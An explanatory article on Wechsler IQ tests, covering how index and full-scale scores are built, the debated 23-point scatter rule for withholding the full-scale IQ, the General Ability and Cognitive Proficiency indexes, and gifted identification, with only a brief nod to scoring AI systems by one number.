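# Uneven IQ profiles: when clinicians withhold a full-scale score, and what that means for rating AI with one number

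## How a Wechsler battery turns subtests into one IQ

An IQ score compares a person's performance on a set of mental tasks with that of other people the same age, with the average set at 100. Psychologists most often use the Wechsler scales, which the American psychologist David Wechsler first published in 1939 and the company Pearson now revises and sells. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is for people aged 16 to 90, and the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) is for ages 6 to 16. In both, an examiner spends about an hour giving one person a series of short tasks, or subtests, such as defining words, copying patterns with blocks and repeating digits. The results yield an index score for each of several broad abilities and one overall score, the full-scale IQ (FSIQ).

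Two people can have the same full-scale IQ and very different index scores. Suppose one person scores 105, slightly above average, on all four indexes of an adult test. Another scores 130 for verbal comprehension, 115 for perceptual reasoning, 92 for working memory and 83 for processing speed. Both have a full-scale IQ of about 106, but the second person has a verbal score that only about 2 people in 100 reach, and works through simple timed tasks more slowly than about 87 in 100.

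Many clinicians think 106 doesn't mean the same thing for both of them, and decline to interpret the total once the highest and lowest index scores are 23 or more points apart. Researchers have disputed that practice for decades. Whether equal totals mean the same thing is now a question for AI systems too, since their abilities are also uneven and testers also summarize them in single indexes. In both cases, the answer depends on what goes into the composite score and what must be true of the parts for their sum to be meaningful.

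### From raw score to full-scale IQ

The examiner first adds up the points on each subtest. This raw score is hard to interpret by itself, since 40 points on a vocabulary test could be excellent or poor. So the publisher tests a norm sample, a group whose make-up mirrors the population, and works out how raw scores are spread at each age. The examiner looks up the person's raw score in the table for their age band and converts it to a subtest score, on a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean. A subtest score of 13 is therefore higher than the scores of about 84% of people the same age.

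Next, the examiner adds the subtest scores that belong to one ability and looks up the sum in a second table, which gives the index score. The examiner finds the full-scale IQ by adding subtest scores, not index scores, and looking up the sum in another table. In recent editions, some subtests count toward an index but not toward the full-scale IQ. Both index scores and the full-scale IQ have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

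Pearson normed the current adult test, the WAIS-5, on 2,020 people tested between February 2023 and January 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the sample has 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band, and that it closely matches the 2022 US census on education, ethnicity, sex and region. Old norms give scores that are too high, because Americans' scores have historically risen by about 3 IQ points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. The same paper compared the WAIS-5 with earlier tests and found a rise of only 1.2 points a decade.

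The scatter in a profile, meaning the distance from the highest index score to the lowest, depends on the reference group. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) scored adults of every age against the table for 25- to 34-year-olds. Processing speed fell steadily from the early twenties, and from the mid-sixties the average was more than a standard deviation below its peak. Verbal comprehension peaked at 45 to 54 and held up well until the late seventies. A 70-year-old who scores 100 on every index therefore has an even profile only in comparison with other 70-year-olds. Scored against the young adults' table, the same answers would produce a marked gap between verbal comprehension and processing speed.

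### Which subtests count toward the total

| Battery | Index scores | Subtests in the full-scale IQ |
|---|---|---|
| WAIS-IV (2008) | Verbal Comprehension, Perceptual Reasoning, Working Memory, Processing Speed | Ten: Similarities, Vocabulary, Information, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Visual Puzzles, Digit Span, Arithmetic, Symbol Search, Coding |
| WISC-V (2014) | Verbal Comprehension, Visual Spatial, Fluid Reasoning, Working Memory, Processing Speed | Seven: Similarities, Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Span, Coding |
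| WAIS-5 (2024) | The same five as the WISC-V | Seven: Similarities, Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Sequencing, Coding |

Verbal comprehension is reasoning with words. Visual spatial tasks are puzzles with shapes, and fluid reasoning tasks are unfamiliar problems. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and processing speed is how fast someone works on easy material. The earlier version of the adult test grouped visual spatial and fluid reasoning tasks under perceptual reasoning.

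The WAIS-5 split that index in two and cut the number of subtests that count toward the total from ten to seven. Each of its five indexes has two subtests, as the chart in Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5* shows, but Visual Puzzles, Running Digits and Symbol Search count only toward their own indexes. So verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning each make up two sevenths of the total, and the other three abilities make up one seventh each.

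Pearson says on its product page, *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*, that taking two subtests from every index would have greatly underemphasized verbal knowledge and fluid reasoning. It adds that the seven-subtest total is more closely related to general intelligence, better predicts outcomes such as school achievement, and minimizes differences between racial and ethnic groups. The total also takes about 45 minutes of testing, compared with 70 for the ten core subtests of the WAIS-IV. These are a publisher's reasons for its own product, and some are judgments about what an IQ should emphasize. The change seems to have little effect on people's relative standing, though. Among 186 people who took both editions, the two full-scale IQs correlated at 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 between two sittings of the WAIS-5.

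The WISC-V is still the current edition of the children's test. In summer 2026, the publisher's newsletter for its examiners, Pearson's *Field Research Examiner* (2026), reported that norming of the WISC-6 was halfway done and that test assignments would continue for another three to four months. A separate Canadian norming study runs until early 2027, according to Pearson's *WISC 6 Canadian Edition Standardization Study (Examiner)*.

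### Correlated abilities and the general factor

Adding a vocabulary score to a symbol-copying score makes some sense because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. A positive correlation measures how strong this tendency is, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Block, Reise and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV*, estimated the correlations between the four WAIS-IV abilities in its norm sample of 2,200 people. The weakest was 0.52, between verbal comprehension and processing speed, and the strongest was 0.80, between perceptual reasoning and working memory. These figures describe the underlying abilities after a statistical model has removed measurement error, so the index scores themselves correlate somewhat less.

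Scores on all mental tests correlate positively, one of the best-replicated findings in psychology. The English psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this pattern early in the twentieth century and summarized it with a single statistical factor, the general factor or *g*. Its cause is still disputed, as Lecerf, Döll and Bastien (2023) recount in *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V (WISC–V^FR^) for Five Age Groups*. Spearman believed *g* was a real common cause of every test score. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that overlap in the abilities used by different tests would produce the same correlations without a general cause. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

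The choice between these theories may not matter much for predicting school grades, since all of them allow for the correlations that make a total useful. It matters more for interpreting the score. In Spearman's theory, the full-scale IQ estimates one quantity that a person has more or less of, and an uneven profile reflects that quantity plus specific strengths, weaknesses and error. In the other two, the total summarizes several things, and it is reasonable to ask how well it does so for a particular person.

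Recent Wechsler scales follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which arranges mental abilities in three layers. *The validity of WISC-V profiles of strengths and weaknesses* (de Jong, 2023) describes a general factor at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it and a range of specific abilities under each of those. The index scores are meant to correspond to broad abilities.

Lecerf and colleagues applied a network method to the norm sample of the French WISC-V (1,049 children) and found three groups of subtests where the publisher has five. The method groups subtests by the links that remain after allowing for all the other subtests. It gave no support for separating visual spatial ability from fluid reasoning, and earlier factor analyses of the American, British, German and Scandinavian versions had also failed to separate the two. The number of indexes is partly a design decision,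 and it affects scatter because a person has more chances of an extreme score on a battery that reports five scores than on one that reports three.

### A worked example

A simplified model makes the arithmetic visible. Take four index scores, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, give them equal weight, and assume a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Their sum has a mean of 400. For its spread, the online textbook chapter Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores* gives the rule: the variance of a sum (the square of its standard deviation) equals all the variances and covariances of the parts added together. Here that means four variances of 225 and twelve covariances of 0.5 × 15 × 15 = 112.5, since each of the six pairs counts twice. The total is 2,250, and its square root is 15 × √10, or about 47.4. Rescaling the sum to the usual IQ metric gives:

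composite = 100 + 15 × (sum − 400) / (15 × √10)

| | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual reasoning | Working memory | Processing speed | Sum | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 420 | 106 |
| Profile B | 130 | 115 | 92 | 83 | 420 | 106 |

The composite is 106, further from 100 than the four scores' average of 105, because being somewhat above average on four things at once is rarer than being somewhat above average on one. The effect grows toward the extremes. Riverside Insights' *Why is my composite score so low* gives the example of a person who scores 70 on both visual processing tests of another battery, the Woodcock-Johnson IV, and gets a composite of around 65.

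Test publishers do not use this formula. They build norm tables from sums of subtest scores, and the subtests do not represent every ability equally. The correlation of 0.5 is also an assumption, and slightly low compared with the WAIS-IV estimates, but a correlation of 0.7 would still put both profiles at 106. With a correlation of zero, the formula gives 110 for both, but each index score would correlate only 0.50 with the composite, compared with 0.79 when the index scores correlate 0.5 with each other. The formula works on any set of scores, related or not, and the correlations make the composite informative about the individual scores.

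The weight given to each ability also affects the IQ. If the abilities count in proportion to their subtests in the WAIS-IV (three each for verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, two each for working memory and processing speed), profile A stays at 106 and profile B rises to 111. If the weights are reversed, B falls to 102. Any sensible weighting gives a person with a flat profile nearly the same IQ, but the IQ of a person with an uneven profile depends in part on the test designer's decisions.

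### Reliability and measurement error

No score is exact, because people guess, tire or have a bad morning. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. For the WAIS-5 full-scale IQ, Winter and colleagues give an average reliability of 0.97, and the index scores range from 0.90 to 0.97. The typical error in points is 15 times the square root of one minus the reliability, or about 2.6 points for the total and 4.7 for the least reliable index. The usual 95% margins are therefore roughly 5 and 9 points either way. A difference between two scores contains the error of both, so error alone could account for a gap of up to about 13 points between two indexes with a reliability of 0.90.

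Composites are more reliable than their parts because errors in different subtests partly cancel out. In a worked example from Individual Psychometrics, three scores with reliabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.76 give a composite with a reliability of 0.92. If all four index scores in the model above had a reliability of 0.90, the composite would reach 0.96. That calculation uses only facts about the norm sample, so it assigns the same margin of error to profiles A and B. It also addresses only the total's precision, while clinicians who withhold the total are concerned that even a precise one could describe person B poorly.

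### Compensatory and noncompensatory rules

A sum or an average is a compensatory rule, meaning a strength in one part can offset a weakness in another. In the model, each point on any index adds about 0.32 points to the composite. Person B scores 35 points higher than person A on verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning combined, and 35 points lower on working memory and processing speed combined, so they get the same composite.

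Under a noncompensatory rule, a high score in one area cannot make up for a low score in another. A driving test that requires candidates to pass both a theory paper and a road test works this way. If a training course required at least 90 on every index, person A would get in and person B, with a processing speed of 83, would not, despite their identical totals. Which rule is better depends on how the score will be used. Adding the parts is a fair model where a person can use strong verbal reasoning to get around slow work, as in much of school and office life, but a bad one for a job with a strict time limit on every task.

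## The rule for withholding the full-scale IQ, and the scores reported in its place

A clinician withholds person B's full-scale IQ so that B's strengths and weaknesses don't cancel out in a single score. Under the 23-point rule, many clinicians instead report narrower composites or only the separate index scores. The rule is about twenty years old, but psychologists have tried to interpret uneven profiles since the 1930s, at first as signs of mental illness.

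### From psychiatric signs to a 23-point rule

Early researchers assumed that healthy people had flat profiles, so scatter seemed a useful sign of disorder. *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ* (Slaughter, 2023) traces how the idea spread. In 1941, the second edition of Wechsler's first test added a chapter on making diagnoses from patterns of scores. Four years later, David Rapaport and colleagues published a system for diagnosing psychiatric disorders this way.

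Some interpretations of score patterns were very specific. *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-V* (Kaufman, Raiford and Coalson, 2016) describes a 1968 text that treated a high score for copying symbols and a low score for repeating digits as a sign that a person controlled anxiety through constant activity. Others thought that failing easy comprehension questions might reflect schizophrenia. In the early 1950s, researchers tested whether score patterns helped with diagnosis and got unfavorable results. By the early 1970s, psychoanalytic theory no longer led the field.

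Alan Kaufman, who had worked with Wechsler on the 1974 revision of the children's test, used profiles for a different purpose, to help children with learning problems. In *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R* (1979), he taught examiners to compare each subtest score with the child's own average and to decide which differences were real using statistics, not just by eye. They then looked for a reason, such as trouble taking in information, storing it or expressing it. Examiners still started with the IQ, but gave more weight to the pattern of subtest scores. Kaufman later acknowledged that nobody had validated the "shared abilities" used to explain why certain subtests were high or low together.

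In 1990, McDermott and colleagues told psychologists to "just say 'no'" to subtest analysis. Many supporters of profile interpretation switched from subtests to index scores, which are more reliable. The switch made it more pressing to decide when the full-scale score was still worth reporting.

In 1998, Aurelio Prifitera, Lawrence Weiss and Donald Saklofske proposed withholding the IQ when fewer than about 10% of people have a gap as large as the test-taker's. In their 2004 guide to the WISC-IV, Dawn Flanagan and Kaufman instead set a fixed threshold of one and a half standard deviations, which is 22.5 points, rounded up to 23. They kept the figure in 2009, and Elizabeth Lichtenberger and Kaufman applied it to the WAIS-IV. Far more than one person in ten turned out to have a gap of at least 23 points, so the fixed threshold withholds the IQ much more often than the 10% rule.

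### The case for a unitary score

Supporters of the rule believe that a composite should represent one cohesive ability. *The Unitary Ability of IQ and Indexes in WAIS-IV* gives Lichtenberger and Kaufman's 2009 definition of a unitary ability as one "represented by a cohesive set of scaled scores," each reflecting a slightly different aspect of it. Scores of 13 on Vocabulary and 12 on Similarities can both be described as good verbal ability, but if the scores are 16 and 8, the average of 12 describes neither. Flanagan, Lichtenberger and Kaufman applied the same reasoning to the full-scale IQ, using index scores in place of subtest scores.

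Person B shows why this view is appealing. B's full-scale IQ of 106 is slightly above average, but none of B's four index scores is within 8 points of it. A teacher who saw only the total would expect too little of B in a discussion and too much in a timed exercise. The total also depends on how the test's designer chose to weight the scores.

There is also a statistical argument. A person with a low total score will usually be low on any particular ability, but Lenhard and Daseking (2022) argue in *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales* that this inference is weaker for a child whose abilities differ far more than usual. They therefore expected the total to predict these children's specific skills less well, especially skills only loosely related to general intelligence, such as basic reading and spelling.

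The definition fits an index better than it fits the full-scale IQ, though. Vocabulary and Similarities are meant to measure the same ability, but test designers include both Vocabulary and Coding in the total because they measure different ones. If Spearman was right about a general cause, a broad total is useful because it averages out B's specific strengths and weaknesses. On this view, a total can estimate general ability well and still describe the person's separate abilities poorly. The 23-point rule doesn't distinguish between a poor estimate of general ability and a poor description of separate abilities.

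### How a clinician applies the rule

For a battery with four indexes, such as the WISC-IV or WAIS-IV, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the lowest index score from the highest. If the difference is less than 23 points, interpret the full-scale IQ. If it is 23 or more, do not.
2. If the full-scale IQ fails, compare verbal comprehension with perceptual reasoning. If they are less than 23 points apart, report the General Ability Index (GAI), a composite of those two abilities, as the estimate of overall ability.
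3. If they are 23 or more points apart, report no global score and describe the abilities separately.
4. Check each index in a similar way, by subtracting its lowest subtest score from its highest. If the difference is 5 or more, do not interpret that index as a single ability.

The 5-point test uses the same threshold as the 23-point test, one and a half standard deviations. Subtest scores have a standard deviation of 3, so the threshold is 4.5, which rounds up to 5. Suppose person B scored 17 on one verbal subtest and 12 on another. A clinician following the fourth step would not interpret even B's verbal comprehension score of 130 as a measure of one ability, and would discuss the two kinds of verbal task separately.

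Many clinicians also report a Cognitive Proficiency Index (CPI), which combines working memory and processing speed, the two abilities the GAI leaves out. The table shows person B's results under the same simplified model as before (equal weights and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of indexes).

| Composite | Abilities included | Gap between highest and lowest | Score | Share of people scoring lower | Decision |
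|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | All four | 47 | 106 | 66% | Withhold |
| GAI | Verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning | 15 | 126 | 96% | Report |
| CPI | Working memory, processing speed | 9 | 86 | 18% | Report |

The two index scores in the GAI add up to 245, which is 45 points above the mean of 200. The sum of two such scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √3, or about 26, so the GAI is 100 + 15 × 45/26, or about 126. The same calculation gives 86 for the CPI.

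The clinician might write that B's abilities vary too widely for one number to summarize them. The clinician would then describe B's reasoning with words and shapes as better than that of about 96% of people the same age, and B's short-term memory and speed as below average. Some clinicians include the full-scale IQ in a table of scores with a note not to interpret it, while others leave it out.

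B has a GAI only because the verbal and perceptual scores are fairly close. If perceptual reasoning were 105 instead of 115, the gap would be 25 points, and the clinician would give no global score. The clinician would have to describe each ability separately, perhaps explaining that B reasons exceptionally well with words, is about average with shapes and patterns, and works slowly on simple timed tasks. For a gifted child in this position, Flanagan and Kaufman recommended using either the verbal or the perceptual score as evidence of giftedness.

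### Why psychologists created the General Ability Index

Prifitera, Weiss and Saklofske introduced the GAI in 1998, for the third edition of the children's test. Lenhard and Daseking explain that the main reason was how schools identified learning disorders. A child could get special education only if achievement in reading, writing or mathematics was well below IQ. But many children with learning disorders also have weak working memory and processing speed, which lower the full-scale IQ and narrow the gap needed to qualify.

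Suppose a school district requires a gap of at least 22 points between a child's ability score and reading score, and a child has a reading score of 80, a full-scale IQ of 98 and a GAI of 105. The child doesn't qualify with the full-scale IQ, because the gap is 18, but does qualify with the GAI, because the gap is 25.

The choice between the full-scale IQ and a replacement score mattered more after the WISC-IV came out in 2003, because memory and speed subtests went from 20% to 40% of the full-scale IQ. In the WISC-V, they are two of the seven subtests in the full-scale IQ, and the General Ability Index (GAI) uses the other five.

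The full-scale IQ and the GAI overlap so much that they are nearly the same for most people. Lenhard and Daseking give a correlation of 0.96. If both scores have a standard deviation of 15, they differ by no more than about 8 points in 95% of people. Person B's difference of 20 points is extreme, partly because the simplified model gives memory and speed half of the total. Still, switching to the GAI can change the score a lot for the children with uneven profiles for whom clinicians use it.

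Lenhard and Daseking also find it odd that the GAI was meant to represent ability in a comparison with achievement. That comparison works best when the two are far apart, so the GAI would have to predict achievement particularly badly to serve its purpose well. But it correlates 0.96 with the full-scale IQ, so it can't predict achievement much worse than the full-scale IQ does. As a simpler explanation for the large gaps in children with learning disorders, they suggest that reading and arithmetic are themselves broad abilities and that these children's abilities are unusually uneven.

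The CPI is less clearly a measure of one ability than the GAI. Working memory and processing speed correlate at only 0.36 in the WISC-V. The CPI's subtests also reflect the general factor, *g*, less strongly, with loadings of 0.36 to 0.65, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for the GAI's subtests. A clinician who rejects the full-scale IQ because it combines unlike abilities therefore needs to justify reporting a CPI. A small gap between B's two scores is not enough, because scores can be similar without measuring the same thing.

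The practical case for the CPI is better. Lenhard and Daseking report that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autistic children have lower CPIs, on average, than their full-scale IQs would predict. Cornoldi and colleagues (2014) found that the GAI was higher than the CPI in children with specific learning disorders but not in those with intellectual disability. A low full-scale IQ can thus have different causes, and reporting both composites helps distinguish them.

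Reporting the GAI alone can mislead. It leaves out working memory and processing speed, which matter in a classroom, so two children with the same GAI but very different working memory will probably not do equally well there. The GAI estimates reasoning, and calling it the child's "true" overall ability assumes that memory and speed aren't part of intelligence.

### Gifted children

The argument against a single total has been especially influential in gifted education. Many American schools admit children to gifted programs by IQ, often with a cutoff of 130, which about 2% of children reach. A child with excellent verbal reasoning and slow handwriting may miss the cutoff. The problem is greater for "twice-exceptional" children, who are gifted and also have a disability.

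In 2008, the National Association for Gifted Children (NAGC), an American organization, advised schools not to require the WISC-IV full-scale IQ. It recommended also accepting the GAI and, in some cases, the verbal or perceptual index alone. NAGC's *Use of the WISC-V for Gifted and Twice Exceptional Identification* gives similar guidance for the current test. According to Gilman, in *Important News for Gifted Children tested on the WISC-V*, the association posted the statement in September 2018 and based it on a study of 390 gifted children at seven American sites. The statement lists six broad composites, including the GAI and the full-scale IQ, and recommends accepting a high score on any one of them.

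One child in the study shows why a full-scale score can mislead. This child scored 150 for verbal comprehension, higher than about 99.9% of children, and 66 for processing speed, higher than about 1%. The child's full-scale IQ was 117. A school that looked only at that number would probably miss both that the child qualifies for a gifted program and that the child needs help.

Across the whole group, the children averaged 132 for verbal comprehension, 120 for visual spatial ability, 122 for fluid reasoning, 115 for working memory and 106 for processing speed. Of the 390 children, 286 (73%) had a gap of at least 23 points, which made their full-scale IQs uninterpretable under the rule. But the average full-scale IQ was 126.6, just over 2 points below the average GAI of 128.9, so the full-scale IQ was not very misleading for the typical child in the study. The average full-scale IQ was also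 well above 119, the average of the five index scores, as is usual for a composite of high scores.

The way the children were selected also guaranteed some scatter. Their parents had brought them to centers for gifted children, and the researchers included only those who scored in about the top 10% on at least one composite. Any group chosen for a high score on one test will, on average, score closer to 100 on other tests, an effect called regression toward the mean. If two indexes correlate at 0.5, children who average 132 on the first should average about 116 on the second. The working memory average of 115 is therefore unremarkable. The processing speed average of 106 is lower, but processing speed is also less closely related to verbal ability than the other indexes are. Lenhard and Daseking similarly note that gifted children's average CPI is roughly what regression toward the mean would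 predict from their full-scale IQ.

The argument about the child with scores of 150 and 66 still holds. But a gap between reasoning and speed is an ordinary result of selecting people for high reasoning scores, and is not in itself a sign of a disability or a faulty total.

NAGC's more recent advice, *Identifying and Serving Gifted Children Who Are Twice Exceptional* (2026), puts less weight on any particular composite. It warns that a disability can hide a child's strengths, especially when schools use composites instead of scores for specific areas such as mathematics or language arts. It adds that a child's strengths can make up for a disability in the early grades, so that nobody notices the need for help. NAGC recommends offering advanced work in the areas where a child is advanced, without requiring advanced skills in the others.

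### Does choosing the composite afterwards raise the score?

In the procedure above, the clinician sees all the scores before choosing which composite represents the person. This could bias the result upward if the clinician doesn't follow the rule consistently.

Someone with person B's scores in reverse (83 for verbal comprehension, 92 for perceptual reasoning, 115 for working memory and 130 for processing speed) also has a simplified full-scale IQ of 106, but a GAI of 86. A clinician who replaces B's 106 with 126 should replace this person's 106 with 86. If clinicians did so every time, the increases and decreases would balance out across the norm sample, since both composites have a mean of 100. A clinician who switches to the GAI only when it is higher biases the reported scores upward.

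If two scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.96, always reporting the higher one biases the average upward by about 1.7 points. The 1.7 points is an average that includes many people whose two scores are almost equal, so the increase is larger among people with uneven profiles.

Choosing among separate index scores has a greater effect, because they overlap less and contain more error. Suppose a person's four abilities are equal and each is measured by an index with a reliability of 0.90. A clinician who reports the highest score as the best evidence of what the person can do will overstate their ability by about 5 points on average, because of measurement error.

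Rules that accept any one of several scores also qualify more children. About 2.3% of children score 130 or more on a given index. If two indexes correlate at 0.5, about 4.1% reach 130 on at least one, and accepting the GAI and the full-scale IQ too raises the share further. Under NAGC's WISC-V guidance, a score also qualifies if its margin of error includes the cutoff. If that margin is 5 points, the effective cutoff on a single score falls from 130 to 125, which about 4.8% of children reach.

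Admitting more children is not necessarily a mistake. A school with an advanced writing program has good reason to use a verbal score, whatever the child's processing speed, but it can choose that score before it tests anyone. The upward bias comes from picking the highest score after testing and treating it as a measure of overall ability. Clinical referrals make this bias more likely, because the people clinicians see are often weak in the areas that the GAI omits. In the groups of children with reading disorders whom the WISC-IV's publisher tested, more than 70% had a full-scale IQ below their GAI.

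### Current practice and guidance

Most American school psychologists appear to follow some version of the rule. Slaughter cites a survey by Kranzler and colleagues (2020), in which 62% of 1,317 practicing school psychologists said they do not interpret the full-scale IQ when index scores differ significantly. The survey was about identifying learning disabilities, so it may not represent psychologists who work in hospitals or the courts. A difference is statistically significant if measurement error alone would rarely produce it, and on the WISC-IV 11 to 13 points could be enough. Some of these psychologists may therefore withhold the full-scale IQ over differences smaller than the rule's 23 points.

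The practice fits a longer habit of emphasizing the parts of a profile. In a survey from 2000, 89% of 354 school psychologists reported using index scores, subtest scores or both. In a 2019 survey, more than half reported routinely using some form of profile analysis.

Students learn the practice from test manuals and textbooks. According to Slaughter, the manuals for the WAIS-IV and WISC-V tell examiners to start with the full-scale IQ and then check for differences among the index scores. If the differences are meaningful, examiners are to set the total aside and concentrate on the profile. The psychologist Ryan McGill objected in 2016 that test manuals give this advice without evidence that it is valid. McGill gave the name "variability hypothesis" to the underlying claim that large differences among scores make the full-scale IQ invalid as a measure of overall ability.

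Textbooks differ in how firmly they state the rule. The *Handbook of Psychological Assessment* (2016), by Gary Groth-Marnat and Jordan Wright, says that global scores gradually become less meaningful as the differences among index scores grow. This is easier to defend than a strict cutoff, since a gap of 23 points is barely different from a gap of 22. Slaughter also lists the 2018 edition of Jerome Sattler's *Assessment of Children* among the works that support withholding the full-scale score. The contents list for a newer edition includes a section titled "Does Scatter Invalidate the Wechsler Full Scale IQ?"

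Kaufman has given up the rule. In January 2014 the Italian psychologist Arturo Orsini emailed him analyses showing that about half of ordinary people in Italy and the United States had index scores at least 23 points apart. In their 2016 book, Kaufman and his colleagues, including Susan Raiford, the main author of the WISC-V manuals, accept that such differences are normal and no longer use them to declare any WISC-V global score uninterpretable. They still want examiners to concentrate on the individual child and play down global scores. But a survey that Kranzler and colleagues published four years after the book found that most school psychologists still withheld the full-scale IQ because of scatter.

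## How common large gaps are, and whether they last

Kaufman gave up the 23-point rule, which has a single cutoff and no retest, because gaps of that size turned out to be common. How rare a gap is among people of the same age is a separate question from whether it is larger than measurement error could explain, and from whether it would appear again if the person took the test next year. A gap of 18 points between two indexes is probably real but also common, and a rare gap may be largely due to the person having a bad day. *Some supplementary methods for the analysis of WAIS-IV index scores* gives clinicians separate figures for how reliable a deviation is and how abnormal it is.

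### Gaps and measurement error

Suppose a person's four abilities are exactly equal and each index has a reliability of 0.90. Measurement error alone will separate the highest and lowest scores by about 10 points on average, and about one such person in 20 will have a gap of 17 or more. The 13-point limit given earlier applies to two scores chosen in advance, which usually differ by less than the highest and lowest of four. Error alone would produce a gap of 23 points in only about 3 in 1,000 of these people, so a clinician who sees one can be fairly sure that the person's abilities differed on the day of the test.

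How much they differed is harder to say, because a difference between two scores is less reliable than the scores themselves. If the two scores have the same spread and correlate at *r*:

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If two indexes each have a reliability of 0.90 and their correlation is 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.80. If the correlation is 0.7, the reliability falls to 0.67, because subtraction removes the ability that the two scores share but keeps the error in both. Each index has a variance of 225, of which 22.5 is error, so the difference has an error variance of 45 in both cases. At a correlation of 0.5, the total variance of the difference is 225, and error makes up a fifth of it. At 0.7, the total is only 135, and error makes up a third.

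Frazier (2004), in *Increasing the reliability of ipsative interpretations*, gives an example from the WAIS-III, an earlier edition of the adult test. Its Verbal IQ had a reliability of 0.97 and its Performance IQ 0.94, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.82. Frazier also warns that making many comparisons raises the risk of a false alarm. A battery of 20 subtests allows 190 comparisons, and to keep the risk of any false alarm to no more than 5%, an examiner would have to test each one at a significance level of 0.0003, which only extreme differences would meet.

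The best estimate of a real gap is therefore smaller than the observed gap. With a reliability of 0.80, the estimate is about 18 points for an observed gap of 23, and about 38 for person B's gap of 47.

Macmann and Barnett (1997), in *Myth of the Master Detective*, tested how such errors affect interpretation. They used the published reliabilities of the WISC-III to simulate two samples of 5,000 cases for each of three conditions: error from the choice of test questions, error from the day of testing, and both together. They concluded that examiners could not confidently interpret differences between index scores or the patterns of strengths and weaknesses that Kaufman's method relied on. They considered the simulation a best case because it left out scoring mistakes and practice effects.

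### Why 23 points is a poor mark of rarity

The distance between a person's highest and lowest scores has a different mean and standard deviation from IQ itself, so the distribution of IQ can't be used to work out how rare a large gap is. Pezzuti explains this in *The GAI and CPI in the Italian standardization of the WAIS-IV*, discussing Flanagan and Kaufman's threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, only 6.7% of people score that far above the mean, but this is the share of people with an IQ above about 122.5, not the share with a gap that large.

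The threshold would work if a clinician chose two indexes and a direction before the test, and if those indexes correlated at 0.5. The difference between them would then have a standard deviation of 15, the same as each index, and about 6.7% of people would score at least 22.5 points higher on the first than on the second. But the rule uses the largest gap among all six pairs of the four indexes, in either direction.

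For several equally correlated index scores, the average distance from highest to lowest is:

average gap = *d* × 15 × √(1 − *r*)

The part that all the scores share raises or lowers them together, so it doesn't change the gap. The rest of each score has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − *r*), or 10.6 points when *r* is 0.5. The multiplier *d* is the average range of independent draws, one for each score, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.13 for two scores, 2.06 for four and 2.33 for five. The full distribution of the range also gives the share of people with a gap of at least 23 points.

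| Index scores | Correlation between them | Average gap | Share with a gap of 23 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 22 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 9 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 17 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 19 | 28% |

If a test has four indexes that correlate at 0.5, the average gap between a person's highest and lowest scores is 22 points, just under the 23-point cutoff. Adding a fifth index raises the average gap above the cutoff, even though people's abilities are the same. A clinician who used this cutoff with the four indexes of the WISC-IV and keeps it for the five of the WISC-V will therefore withhold the full-scale score more often.

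A cutoff near the average gap also makes the decision unreliable. In the four-index model with a correlation of 0.5, more than a third of people have a gap within 5 points of the 23-point cutoff. The typical error in a difference between two indexes is nearly 7 points, so whether many of these people get a full-scale IQ depends on chance.

### Corrected thresholds

Hulbert, Orsini and Pezzuti made this criticism of the children's test in *The unitary ability of IQ in the WISC-IV and its computation* (2014), and extended it to the adult test in the United States and Italy in *The Unitary Ability of IQ and Indexes in WAIS-IV*. Their correction still uses 1.5 standard deviations, but applies it to the distribution of gaps between each person's highest and lowest index scores. They calculate this gap for everyone in the norm sample and set the threshold at the mean gap plus 1.5 standard deviations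 of the gaps.

In Pezzuti's results for the Italian WAIS-IV, the average gap among 1,424 people aged 16 to 69 was 22.6 points, with a standard deviation of 10.0, so the threshold is 38. Among 750 people aged 70 to 90, the average was 17.5 and the standard deviation 8.8, so the threshold is 31. Under the equal-correlation model, these averages imply that about 45% of the younger group and about 23% of the older group would fail the 23-point rule. A single cutoff can't mark equally rare gaps across all ages, countries and editions.

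The correction changes many decisions, but a clinician would still withhold person B's full-scale IQ because B's gap of 47 points exceeds the new threshold of 38. Pezzuti's example, a 45-year-old with index scores of 100, 126, 85 and 98, has a gap of 41, which is also above the threshold. Someone with a gap of 30 would get a full-scale IQ under the new threshold but not under the old one.

The scores that replace the total need their own thresholds. Pezzuti would use the GAI only if verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning are no more than 24 points apart, or 20 for people aged 70 and over. For the CPI, the limits are 26 and 21. These limits are close to the original 23 because each score uses only two indexes, which is nearly the situation in which the old calculation works.

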